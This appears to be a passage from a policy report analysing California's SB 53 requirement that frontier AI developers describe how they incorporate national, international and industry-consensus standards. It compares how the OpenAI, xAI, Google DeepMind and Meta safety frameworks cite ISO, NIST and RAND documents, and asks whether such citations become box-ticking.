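A statement like that would be slightly better evidence of industry consensus than a signatory's. Signatories accept the whole chapter, including measures they may dislike, while Dogwood would have chosen only measures it was willing to adopt. The advantage is slight because Dogwood also has to satisfy the AI Act and might have chosen those measures as the easiest way to do so.

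## Industry-consensus best practices and how to tell when consensus exists

A developer can look up whether NIST or ISO has published a document, but nobody keeps an official list of industry-consensus best practices. The developer therefore has to work out which practices qualify, and so does an attorney general who disagrees with the developer's conclusion.

### Common, best and consensus practices

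A common practice is one that most developers follow. A best practice works better than the known alternatives. A consensus practice is one that the relevant people agree developers should follow.

Suppose ten of 12 developers give outside testers one week with each new model because their release schedules leave no more time. The other two allow two months, and their testers find far more problems. Although one week is the common practice, nobody thinks it is the best. Two months may well be, but there is no consensus on it unless most of the other ten developers accept that they should allow it too.

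The clause combines the last two ideas, so a practice qualifies if the industry agrees that it is best. Wide use is evidence of agreement, but weak evidence if companies adopted the practice for another reason, such as a legal requirement. The agreement need not be unanimous. ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. By that definition, an objection from one small company would not prevent a consensus, though one from Meta probably would.

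A practice also has to be specific enough for an outsider to tell who follows it, and "test models responsibly" is not.

### Whose agreement counts

The legislature wrote "industry" before "consensus", so a practice needs developers' agreement to qualify. "Industry" might include companies that test or insure models, but it is very unlikely to include academics or governments. Their views still matter to whether a practice is best. If biosecurity researchers had shown that a popular test misses dangerous abilities, a developer that knew this and still presented the test as best practice would risk making a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

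Developers also disagree about which of them speak for the industry. In September 2026 Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), Gomez agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to who was writing them. Cohere has a commercial interest in the dispute, but it matters for the clause because the number of developers found to follow a practice depends heavily on which ones are counted.

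### The Seoul commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are the closest thing to a statement of best practice signed by the whole industry. The British and South Korean governments announced them at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at first, including Chinese, Korean and Emirati ones, and four more joined later. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists eight "current best practices". Some are recognisable safety measures, such as testing models by attacking them ("red-teaming") and protecting unreleased weights. Another, building AI to help with "the world's greatest challenges", is an aim rather than a practice.

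The signatories also promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable and explain how the company chose them. If a company could not keep a model's risks below the thresholds, it promised not to develop or deploy the model. One paragraph reads like a forerunner of the standards clause, because it commits companies to "contribute to and take into account emerging best practice, international standards, and science".

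The text doesn't set up a body to check any of this. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of what the signatories have published, shows that 12 of the 20 had published a framework by December 2025, ten months after the deadline. Six had published none, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. Of the other two, IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

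### The Frontier Model Forum

In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), companies promised to establish or join a forum to develop and adopt shared best practices. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists one board member from each of these six companies. A company can join only if it has the resources to build or deploy frontier models at scale and a documented record on safety.

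The Forum publishes short briefs and longer technical reports on subjects such as testing for dangerous capabilities, setting thresholds and outside assessment. It draws on outside specialists, and its publications describe and recommend practices, but it does not report whether its members follow them. It also acknowledges that the field is unsettled. Eight of the 18 issue briefs on its publications list up to July 2026 have "preliminary", "early" or "emerging" in the title, so a developer that cites one of those eight as settled consensus is claiming more than the Forum did.

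### METR's survey

METR, the nonprofit whose sample framework pairs California's law with the EU Code, also compares developers' published safety policies. The first version of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) covered only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The December 2025 version covers 12 companies and counts how many policies contain each of nine elements.

| Element | Policies, out of 12 | Missing from |
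|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 | None |
| Accountability | 12 | None |
| Updates to the policy | 12 | None |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
| Timing of evaluations | 9 | Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
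| Drawing out a model's full abilities in tests | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |

The three elements that every policy contains are also among the vaguest. For example, a policy counts as having accountability whether it creates a dedicated officer and a yearly outside review, as Anthropic's did, or mainly assigns "risk owners", as xAI's did.

The table also shows that the degree of consensus depends on which developers are counted. The policies of the six companies on the Forum's board contain 53 of a possible 54 elements, and the only one missing is halting development, which Amazon's policy lacks. The other six policies contain 36 of 54, so there is close to a consensus inside the Forum but much less agreement outside it.

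METR's figures are based on companies' documents, not their conduct, and METR isn't a detached observer because it introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. Some of the documents have also changed since. METR used version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, but its *Published company policies* lists five later versions, from 3.0 in February 2026 to 3.4.

### The Appia Foundation

The newest candidate is the Appia Foundation, launched on 17 June 2026 by the Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. Its 13 initial members include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Anthropic, Amazon, Meta or xAI. Most of the other members make or use AI in fields such as industrial equipment and payments, and one, Armilla AI, joined for the benefit of insurers. Members write Appia's specifications in working groups, according to Nemko Digital, a testing company that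 is also a member.

Appia intends to turn international standards into criteria that an assessor can apply. If a model's developer shows that it meets the relevant criteria, a company that builds a product on the model can reuse that evidence and needs to assess only its own part. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes this as a missing "trust layer" in which third parties check conformity.

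Unlike the Seoul commitments and the Forum, Appia would involve outside checking, but it had not yet written the specifications when it launched. It may also have little to do with catastrophic risk, since its executive director, Craig Shank, introduced it by talking about AI decisions on loans, schools and jobs. Only three leading developers are among its founders, so a finished specification would at first be an industry document, but not evidence of consensus among frontier developers.

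### Testing for consensus: capability thresholds

Nine of the 12 policies covered by METR set capability thresholds, but the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) stated in February 2025 that "all safety frameworks" set predefined thresholds. Part of the difference may be because several companies published their frameworks later that year, or the Forum may have used "thresholds" more loosely. Either way, a developer that had copied the Forum's statement into its own framework would have been making an inaccurate claim by December.

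On biological weapons, developers agree on more than having some kind of threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) claims an "emerging industry consensus" on a core threshold, and the policies METR quotes partly support this. Eight of the nine describe a model that helps people with limited skills or resources to cause serious harm with such weapons. xAI's policy instead requires its model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry, which measures how well the safeguards work rather than what the model can do.

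The eight still differ on what they compare the model with. OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's is a world without generative AI. Amazon compares its model with other publicly available research and tools. Suppose 10 per cent of novices could complete a dangerous task with 2021 tools, 30 per cent with today's public tools, and 35 per cent with a new model. The model adds 25 percentage points over OpenAI's baseline but only 5 over Amazon's. The gap will widen as public tools improve, because Amazon's baseline rises with them while OpenAI's stays fixed.

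Having capability thresholds is therefore very probably an industry-consensus best practice, and so is having one for helping novices with biological weapons. There is no consensus on how much help a model must be able to give to cross that threshold.

### Testing for consensus: outside testing before release

METR's table has no row for outside testing, perhaps because none of the 12 passages it quotes under accountability commits a developer to independent testing of every major model before release. OpenAI's comes closest, but it applies only if the company decides that a release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". Meta involves external experts "where appropriate". Anthropic's policy promised to seek outside experts' input on its assessments, and also promised a roughly yearly review of whether the company had followed its own procedures. METR quotes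 selectively, so some policies may promise more elsewhere.

The Seoul text is no firmer. Companies should consider results from independent evaluators "as appropriate" and explain how, "if at all", outsiders are involved.

Developers nevertheless submit models for testing. OpenAI reports that testing by the American and British government institutes led to concrete improvements in its systems. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that the British institute has no legal power to access models, that it depends on the companies' goodwill, and that its access is under threat. If companies can stop a practice whenever they like, it is hard to show that they think they ought to follow it, even if the practice is common.

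Two developments in 2026 brought agreement closer. In July, a network of government institutes from nine countries and the European Union completed its first guidance on evaluation, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance is evidence of what governments consider good testing, but it would become industry consensus only if developers adopted it. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that in September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment that includes independent audits. But Amazon and Microsoft did not sign, and an auditor who confirms that a company follows its internal controls may not have tested whether its models would help with weapons.

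For now, a developer can safely claim a consensus only that outsiders should sometimes take part in assessing models. If it writes that it follows "industry best practice on pre-release testing by third parties", readers can't tell what it has promised.

### Testing for consensus: security levels for model weights

Eleven of the 12 policies cover the security of model weights, and fewer cover thresholds. Several link stronger protection to more dangerous capabilities, but they describe that protection in very different ways.

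Five developers define their security goals at least partly by the attackers they mean to stop. For models with high-risk capabilities, Microsoft aims to resist most cybercrime groups and insiders. xAI claims protection against a "motivated non-state actor". Anthropic's standard for its more dangerous models also covered state-sponsored programmes, but only those using broad, untargeted techniques. Magic aims to make theft extremely difficult for non-state groups and eventually for states. G42's highest levels should withstand concerted attempts with state support. Google DeepMind instead assigns each capability a security level in line with a scale from RAND, an American research organisation. A model that gives significant help with biological weapons gets level 2, and one that can fully automate AI research gets level 4.

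The remaining five policies mostly list measures such as encryption and restricted access, and the passages METR quotes don't state which attackers those measures should stop. Meta's strictest tier requires protection only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". A developer could match Cohere's list of controls and still fall well short of G42's aim, yet both that developer and G42 could truthfully report that they secure their weights.

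Companies also may not do what they have written. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of earlier voluntary commitments, which found that companies had kept them unevenly and had done least on securing model weights, the second most widely shared commitment in METR's table. Outsiders may underrate companies' security measures, though, because companies have good reason to keep them secret.

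Google DeepMind's policy recommends security level 4 for automated AI research but adds that "the frontier AI field as a whole" must take this on. This is because even if one company spends heavily to protect its weights, thieves can steal from a less protected rival with an equally capable model. A shared minimum would therefore help most, but developers have not agreed on one.

### The circularity objection

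California's legislature called publishing a framework a best practice because the major developers already published theirs. The standards clause then points developers to best practices for the framework's contents. To identify these practices, a developer will mostly look at other developers' frameworks or at publications by the Frontier Model Forum, whose board consists of six developers. In April 2025, the Forum cited the 12 published frameworks as "demonstrating a growing industry consensus".

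Suppose six companies each truthfully write that they use outside testers "where appropriate", and a joint report accurately describes this as an emerging practice. A year later, each company can truthfully cite the report to show that its framework incorporates industry best practice, even though none of them has changed anything it does.

The same process can also lower the standard, because a duty to incorporate consensus practice does not stop the consensus from weakening. Eight of METR's 12 policies include conditions for halting development. If three companies dropped theirs, only five would remain, and a developer without such conditions could accurately report that most of the industry does not have them.

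Outsiders do have some influence. METR, which is not a developer, introduced the idea of these policies, and two governments announced the Seoul commitments. Biosafety experts from outside the companies helped shape the Forum's threshold. Britain's AI Security Institute has started to identify the practices it thinks developers most urgently need, and its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that AI progress has outpaced several existing practices. But the Institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements", so its proposals become consensus practice only when developers accept them.

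Developers may soon control the process more formally. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, modelled on FINRA, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who wanted an organisation to test the most powerful systems before release. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies now intend to proceed without government oversight and hope to launch by early 2027. Such a body could write down practices that are now vague, and perhaps check them, which would be an improvement. But its founders would be three of the companies that must follow the best practices it defines.

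### What codifying existing practice achieves

Defenders of the law reasonably reply that turning a voluntary practice into a duty prevents companies from quietly giving it up. Before 2026, a developer under commercial pressure could have deleted or ignored its framework, and the Seoul signatories that never published one faced no penalty. A large developer in California now risks a penalty if it deletes or ignores its framework. The practice began with the companies, but that doesn't weaken the argument. Legislators often require everyone to do what the more careful firms already do, partly because those firms have shown that it is possible.

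The reply is convincing about publication, which the law itself requires, but much less so about the practices inside the framework. A developer can still remove its conditions for halting development, as long as it does so openly and gives a reason. Publicity may discourage one company from going first, but it will have less effect if several make the same change within a few months, since each can then point to the others.

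The reply also doesn't show that existing practices are good enough. Bengio and colleagues found no clear methods for deciding what level of risk is acceptable or which safeguards a given capability requires. If all the developers' frameworks have the same gap, codifying their practices preserves it.

The mandate also makes consensus harder to detect. Until 2025, a published framework was some evidence that a company thought frameworks were worthwhile, although the Seoul promise and the approaching EU rules had already weakened that evidence. Large developers now publish frameworks because they must. The International AI Safety Report 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that most risk management remains voluntary, even as a few jurisdictions make some of it law. Evidence of real agreement will increasingly have to come from practices that developers adopt without a statute or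 code requiring them.

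## What developers have written about standards

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 and uses it as its California framework. OpenAI addresses the standards clause in two sentences, totaling 56 words, at the end of the introduction. It describes its approach as "informed by" emerging national and international standards, and gives ISO 42001, the NIST AI RMF and frontier safety laws as examples. It also says that it "draws on" METR's proposal for responsible scaling policies and on "industry best practices".

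### Passages that name standards

OpenAI addresses all three parts of the clause, but it does not cite editions or clause numbers for the standards, or give an example of a protocol that it wrote or changed because of one. Its list includes laws, which are not standards, and one of them is presumably the law that requires the framework. It also mentions industry best practices without identifying any.

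The same document describes how OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, responds to incidents, and reassesses the whole framework at least once every 12 months. ISO/IEC 42001 covers all of these subjects, but OpenAI doesn't match any of its procedures to the relevant clause. A reader therefore can't tell whether OpenAI took any of them from ISO or would have had them anyway.

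The yearly reassessment helps with the problem of undated citations. OpenAI lists "new industry best practices and standards" among the factors its legal team considers, so a new edition of ISO/IEC 42001 could prompt a change to the framework.

xAI (2025) gave a slightly more specific answer in the framework it dated 30 December 2025, two days before California's duty began. It wrote that it "references" the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 and practices from the Frontier Model Forum, such as red-teaming protocols. It also wrote that it evaluates these sources in annual reviews and integrates them into its benchmarks and safeguards. As an example, it mentioned aligning WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, with "biosecurity consensus". This was not very clear, but it did point to a particular test, and a reader could have asked which questions xAI had changed and whose consensus it had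 followed.

xAI (2026) removed that example from the version that took effect on 30 June, along with the reference to the Forum. The passage shrank from 47 words to 30 and no longer mentions best practices at all.

The remaining text is also harder to check. xAI still writes that it integrates the two standards into benchmarks and safeguards, but neither the AI RMF nor ISO/IEC 42001 contains a benchmark. In December xAI named several of its tests and set two numerical limits. To be released, a model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry and be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. The June version has no named benchmarks or numerical limits, so readers cannot check either for the influence of a standard.

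xAI's June document contains no change log and no reasons for the cuts. The law requires a published justification for material changes, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes, though xAI may have published one separately. Removing one example from the standards passage is probably not material. Removing both numerical limits is harder to dismiss as minor.

Like OpenAI, xAI could have connected its existing procedures to the standards it names. It writes that it may temporarily shut down a system if leaving it running would materially and unjustifiably increase a risk. This procedure closely resembles Manage 2.4 in the AI RMF, which covers mechanisms for deactivating a system. xAI could have added one sentence naming the subcategory and the staff responsible for the shutdown.

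Legal advice may partly explain why OpenAI and xAI both chose to cite ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's AI RMF. An article in the National Law Review recommends aligning a framework with "established standards such as NIST AI 600-1 or ISO/IEC 42001". Neither company names AI 600-1, NIST's Generative AI Profile, even though it lists help with biological and chemical weapons among its risks and the more general AI RMF does not.

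### Frameworks that name no national or international standard

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, names no NIST or ISO document. Google describes the framework as "informed by the broader conversation" on frontier AI frameworks, and a footnote gives six links. Two lead to British government guidance from 2023 and METR's collection of safety policies. The other four lead to two Anthropic pages, an OpenAI page and technical reports from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own group.

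The footnote is a reasonable start on industry-consensus best practices, although Google does not explain what it took from any of the six sources. The framework does not mention any national or international standards, unless the British guidance counts. A government department published that guidance without a standards body's approval.

Google discusses national and international standards in documents other than its Frontier Safety Framework, which does not describe the company's approach to them. Google's report to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, links to NIST's page on the AI RMF. *A pragmatic approach to AI governance in America*, a Google policy paper, proposes an oversight body that could "progress and promote national and international standards" and presents the Frontier Safety Framework as something such a body could build on.

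Version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated April 2026, names no outside standard or code of practice either. Meta refers to "best practices" several times without giving a source. For example, it promises to describe its evaluation results "in line with best practices", and says it may change the computing threshold at which it treats a model as frontier AI in response to "evolving standards or industry best practices".

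Meta gives details of the "best practices for elicitation" it follows, meaning ways of drawing out a model's full abilities during tests. It may train a version of the model that does not refuse requests. In tests of agents, it gives the model suitable tools and a generous budget of text, then reads the transcripts for failures that would be easy to fix. An investigator could check whether Meta did these things. Meta's description is more informative than OpenAI's general reference to best practices, but it does not show that developers agree on the practice. METR's survey found elicitation in only seven of 12 policies.

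Neither company presents its document as its California framework. Google mentions the state's law only in the web address of one link, and Meta does not mention it. But Meta very probably wrote its revision with the law in mind, because it defines frontier AI using the law's threshold of 10^26 operations and plans to give "relevant authorities" summaries of its assessments of internal use.

If these documents are the companies' California frameworks, both have left a gap. Even Alder, the invented developer that rejects outside standards, says that it rejects them. The other nine statutory items already require every framework to describe the developer's methods, so the standards clause would add nothing if that description satisfied it. This weakens any argument by Google and Meta that their long accounts of their own methods show their approach, which is to rely on those methods. Either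 company could fill the gap with a paragraph, even one explaining why it does not use the standards.

### More specific citations on security

OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind are all more precise about security than about risk management in general.

OpenAI describes its security and privacy programme as "aligned with" ISO 27001, 27017, 27018 and 27701. ISO 27017 covers cloud services, while 27018 and 27701 cover personal data and so have little to do with stolen model weights. OpenAI also claims ISO 27001 certification and cites SOC 2 Type II audits, in which an independent accountant reports on whether a company's controls worked over a period of time. It does not give the scope of its ISO 27001 certificate, so readers cannot tell whether an auditor examined the systems that hold unreleased weights.

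The framework then lists safeguards for those weights, such as encryption, approval by more than one person, detailed logs and building inspections. These are specific enough to check, but OpenAI does not match any of them to a clause in the four standards.

xAI writes that it has "adopted" its security standards "based on the NIST 800-171 Rev.3 framework", with support from SOC 2 Type II evaluations. NIST wrote Special Publication 800-171 for contractors and other outside organisations that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. It is a sensible choice for weights because it concentrates on confidentiality. xAI also gives the revision number, so a reader knows which text to consult. "Based on" still leaves open how many of the requirements xAI meets, and the three safeguards it lists (encryption, access controls and real-time monitoring) are only a small part of what the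 publication covers.

In December, xAI named no security standard but claimed that its measures were "sufficient" to stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical information about its models. The June version identifies the NIST document xAI started from but no longer states what the safeguards can withstand. Instead, xAI promises to maintain a documented security goal that identifies the attackers it means to resist.

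Google DeepMind makes the most careful citation of all. It sets its security levels in line with a report by RAND, gives the page numbers, and explains that it has adopted RAND's goals and principles but not the concrete measures in the same report. The citation also affects what Google recommends for each dangerous capability:

- For models that give significant help with weapons, cyberattacks or harmful manipulation, it recommends "Security Level 2+". This is RAND's second level with extra protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals.
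- For models that have substantially accelerated AI development, it recommends level 3.
- For models that can fully automate the work of its AI research teams, it still recommends level 4.

Version 3.1 introduced the "2+" level. Google writes only that the additional measures "may include" steps such as background checks, dedicated teams for insider risk and a 24-hour response service.

Google also allows a large exception, under which it may accept a lower level if it judges the security adequate, for instance because it matches what other companies apply to similar models. So a rival's weak security could help to justify Google's own. Even so, Google's use of RAND's work is the clearest case in the four frameworks of an outside document shaping a protocol. That document is not a standard, and Google quotes RAND's own warning that its lists of measures are "neither a complete standard nor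 a compliance regime".

### The passages compared

The table covers the current frameworks of OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon are outside the count.

| Passage | Outside sources named | Wording | Edition or section | Practice tied to the source | Certification claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, general | ISO/IEC 42001, NIST AI RMF, METR's proposal | "informed by", "draws on" | None | None | None |
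| OpenAI, security | ISO 27001, 27017, 27018 and 27701; SOC 2 | "aligned with", "supported by" | None | Safeguards listed but not matched | ISO 27001 |
| xAI, general | NIST AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 | "references", "integrate" | None | Yearly evaluation of both documents | None |
| xAI, security | NIST SP 800-171, SOC 2 | "based on", "supported by" | Revision 3 | Safeguards listed but not matched | None |
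| Google DeepMind, general | British government, METR, Anthropic, OpenAI, Frontier Model Forum | "informed by" | None | None | None |
| Google DeepMind, security | RAND report | "in line with" | Pages 21–22 | Security level for each critical capability | None |
| Meta, whole framework | None | "best practices" | None | Methods for drawing out abilities | None |

Two of the four developers name the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2. Two credit METR. None claims in its framework to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate or to conform to the standard, and only OpenAI claims any certification.

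No developer in the table cites ISO 31000 or ISO/IEC 23894, the risk management guidance that Ziosi and colleagues used to assess earlier frameworks. This is surprising because those documents cover setting criteria, estimating likelihood and harm, and deciding which risks to accept, the steps that take up most of a framework. Developers may prefer to cite ISO/IEC 42001 because it is better known and a company can obtain a certificate for it.

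Developers can follow a practice found in a standard without citing the standard. Google's and Meta's frameworks are the two that name no ISO document, but both companies assess risk before and after safeguards. Google calls these "inherent" and "residual" risk. ISO/IEC Guide 51 requires the same two evaluations, which are basic to ISO's approach, though the companies may not have taken the idea from ISO.

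### The influence of the EU Code

The EU Code of Practice most visibly changed these frameworks, but neither of the general passages that cite standards mentions it by name. xAI's December framework covered two categories of risk, malicious use and loss of control. The June version listed four: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. These are the four risks that the Code's signatories must always assess, and xAI credits the Code's Safety and Security chapter in a footnote. The new version also follows the Code's sequence of steps, from identifying a risk to deciding whether it is acceptable.

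A comparison of xAI's two versions shows what the Code contributed. No similar change suggests the influence of the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001, although both versions cite them.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind cover harmful manipulation too, and both describe their work on it as exploratory. Meta, which declined to sign the Code, does not list manipulation as a risk domain. California's definition of catastrophic risk does not mention it, so the Code is the most likely reason for the difference, though the companies' own research may also have contributed.

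OpenAI names the Code earlier in its introduction as a legal regime that the framework must satisfy. It also cites Appendix 2.2 of the Code when explaining that it need not update a report on a model that is "similarly safe or safer". OpenAI could describe its use of ISO/IEC 42001 in the same way, by identifying the provision it relies on and what it does because of that provision.

### Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon

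Anthropic was the first major developer to publish its plan for complying with SB 53, on 19 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Its Frontier Compliance Framework covers cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. Anthropic says the framework contains a tiered system for evaluating models, an account of its safeguards, and procedures for protecting model weights and responding to incidents. The announcement names no NIST or ISO document, but it is a short summary, and the framework itself may cite some.

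Anthropic cites ISO/IEC 42001 outside the framework, on its *Voluntary commitments* web page. The page includes the standard's year ("ISO/IEC 42001:2023"), which OpenAI and xAI leave out.

Microsoft, too, makes specific claims about standards in documents other than its frontier framework. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* states that the company aligns its development and release of AI with the four functions of NIST's AI RMF, and it lists what the company did under each. Under Map, for example, Microsoft improved its classification of risks and introduced new methods for anticipating threats from AI agents. The report connects the AI RMF to actual work more directly than OpenAI's or xAI's framework does.

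Microsoft's ISO/IEC 42001 certificates cover named products. IT Brief Australia lists Microsoft 365 Copilot, Foundry and GitHub Copilot among them, and Microsoft has also announced certification for its Security Copilot. Customers can see which products the audits covered, but a certificate for GitHub Copilot gives them little information about how Microsoft decides whether a new model could help someone build a weapon.

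Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), the company's document on catastrophic risk, sets out processes to which developers' best evaluation and risk-management techniques can be applied "as they mature". The passage leaves room for better methods but does not identify the methods Microsoft considers best today.

Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework is one of the 12 policies in METR's survey. Amazon's cloud business holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for four named services, so its certification, like Microsoft's, covers commercial products.

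Where a company makes these statements affects their legal force. If Microsoft stopped following the four NIST functions, it would not breach its framework unless the framework contained the same promise.

### Separate compliance documents and single frameworks

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a compliance document for regulators and an older, voluntary safety policy. According to OpenAI (2026), its Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks, and the Frontier Governance Framework applies the relevant parts to specific legal duties. The voluntary policy can use a different definition of catastrophic risk and does not depend on statutory computing thresholds. Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other regulation, while its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary.

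Keeping a voluntary policy separate from the compliance document lets a company experiment. Suppose Cedar, the invented developer that makes firm promises, wants to try a demanding new test for deception in its models. If Cedar has only one document, a promise to run the test becomes enforceable as soon as it is published, so its lawyers may insist on weaker wording or on leaving the promise out. With two documents, Cedar can put the promise in its voluntary policy, learn whether the test works, and move the promise into the compliance document later.

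The danger is that Cedar never moves it. Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because the law prevents companies from quietly abandoning their commitments as competition grows. A commitment that appears only in the Responsible Scaling Policy lacks that protection.

The division between OpenAI's two documents is not entirely clear. OpenAI writes that they "together describe" its practices, and it refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on how it governs deployment. Internal governance is one of the ten statutory items. California's attorney general could argue that OpenAI has made the appendix part of its framework by relying on it for that item. OpenAI would answer that it offered the appendix as additional reading, which is probably the better interpretation of the text.

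Having two documents also affects where standards appear. References to ISO and NIST documents naturally go in the compliance document, because an item in the statute calls for them, but a company's own view of good practice may go in its voluntary policy. Anthropic describes its voluntary policy as "reflecting what we believe best practices should be", even where that differs from what regulation requires. Someone who reads only the compliance document could therefore miss the practices that Anthropic considers best.

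This may be consistent with the clause, which concerns practices that the industry agrees on. Anthropic's view of what developers ought to do may be well ahead of any consensus. But if a practice in the voluntary policy has become generally accepted, it belongs in the compliance document too.

Google DeepMind appears to have kept a single framework. Its first version dates from May 2024, before SB 53 existed, and Google has since revised it without reorganising it around the ten statutory items. That probably explains why the only outside document the framework cites in detail supports the security levels, and why it has no general passage on standards. But xAI also uses a single document, and includes such a passage. Format seems to influence where a developer mentions standards more than whether it does.

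If version 3.1 is Google's California framework, Google has a duty to comply with its commitments on RAND's levels, subject to all their exceptions. OpenAI could put a similar commitment only in its Preparedness Framework and revise it without publishing a justification under the statute.

### Comments from outside reviewers

In the 2026 review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a staff member of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, tentatively welcomes Google's decision. The reviewer argues that OpenAI and Anthropic did not need separate compliance documents, and praises the new "2+" security level, particularly its measures against insiders.

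The review's main criticisms are that Google makes few firm commitments to involve outside experts, does not explain the difference between "significant" and "severe" harm from weapons, defines one of its new thresholds vaguely, and gives too little detail on who makes decisions. The absence of national and international standards is not among them. The reviewer was assessing how well the framework manages risk, not whether it satisfies each item in California's law, so the lack of criticism on this point does not imply approval. It does suggest that a specialist can review a framework closely without treating the standards passage as important.

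Ziosi and colleagues compared developers' earlier frameworks with international standards in much more depth, but they examined the substance of the risk management and finished before any of the four versions in the table appeared. No regulator is known to have commented publicly on the wording of a standards passage. New York's new office may be the first, because from 1 January 2027 it will administer a law that requires the description "in detail", and OpenAI's general passage is still 56 words long.

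## Whether citing standards becomes box-ticking

A box-ticking citation names a standard to satisfy the clause, but no practice follows from it. The charge that the standards clause will produce little else can be put as a short argument:

1. The clause requires developers only to describe their approach to standards.
2. A description costs very little to write.
3. Nobody has to check it.
4. Therefore developers will cite standards without changing what they do.

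The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because some companies do more than the law requires. Anthropic obtained its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate almost a year before California's duty began. A safer conclusion is that the clause gives developers no reason to make changes they would not have made anyway.

### Only a description

The clause clearly requires only a description. In November 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, made a similar complaint about SB 53 as a whole. The group welcomed the law as a first step but quoted Governor Newsom's remark that the bill "does a little, not enough" and opposed copying it at the federal level.

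Its main objection is that SB 53 sets no minimum for what a company promises. A developer could write, in effect, that "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks". Even a company that found a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already on the market would have no statutory duty to reduce it.

The first example is overstated, since a document with no mitigations would probably not meet the law's definition of a framework. But the group is right that very thin mitigations could pass, and it is entirely right about standards, because Alder, the invented developer that follows no outside standard and explains why, complies with California's clause.

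Defenders of SB 53 can reply that it is meant to make companies disclose what they do, so that later laws rest on better evidence. The disclosures are intended to ease what Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early may entrench bad policies and acting too late may leave society exposed. On this view, the clause on standards could succeed without changing anyone's conduct, as long as officials learned which standards developers find useful and which they ignore.

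That argument is a good defence of disclosure in general, but not of the passages developers have written, because an official who reads that a framework is "informed by" ISO/IEC 42001 learns almost nothing about whether the standard is useful.

### What a description costs

A vague description takes little effort to write. xAI's current passage on standards, for example, is 30 words long. A precise description is more burdensome, mostly because a developer that promises a particular practice can face legal penalties for dropping it.

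The usual answer to the concern that developers will cite standards without acting on them is the rule against materially false or misleading statements. If a developer claims that a standard led it to start a yearly audit and no audit exists, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million. But the rule doesn't cover statements too vague to be false, so the developer that writes the most specific and useful passage takes the most risk.

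A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong, made the related objection that a company is safest saying nothing about catastrophic risk if it might later have to defend any statement it makes. Large developers can avoid the subject in interviews and blog posts, which the law doesn't require, but their frameworks must address all ten statutory items.

California's legislature amended the bill to add an exception for honest and reasonable statements, which State Assembly staff listed among the amendments that narrowed the bill. The exception gives a developer a defence if it describes a practice in detail and gets one detail wrong, so its lawyers have slightly less reason to insist on vagueness.

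### Who might check

Of the three states, only Illinois will require anyone to check whether a company's practices match its framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation expects enforcement in California to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. It therefore expects only fairly egregious cases to be pursued.

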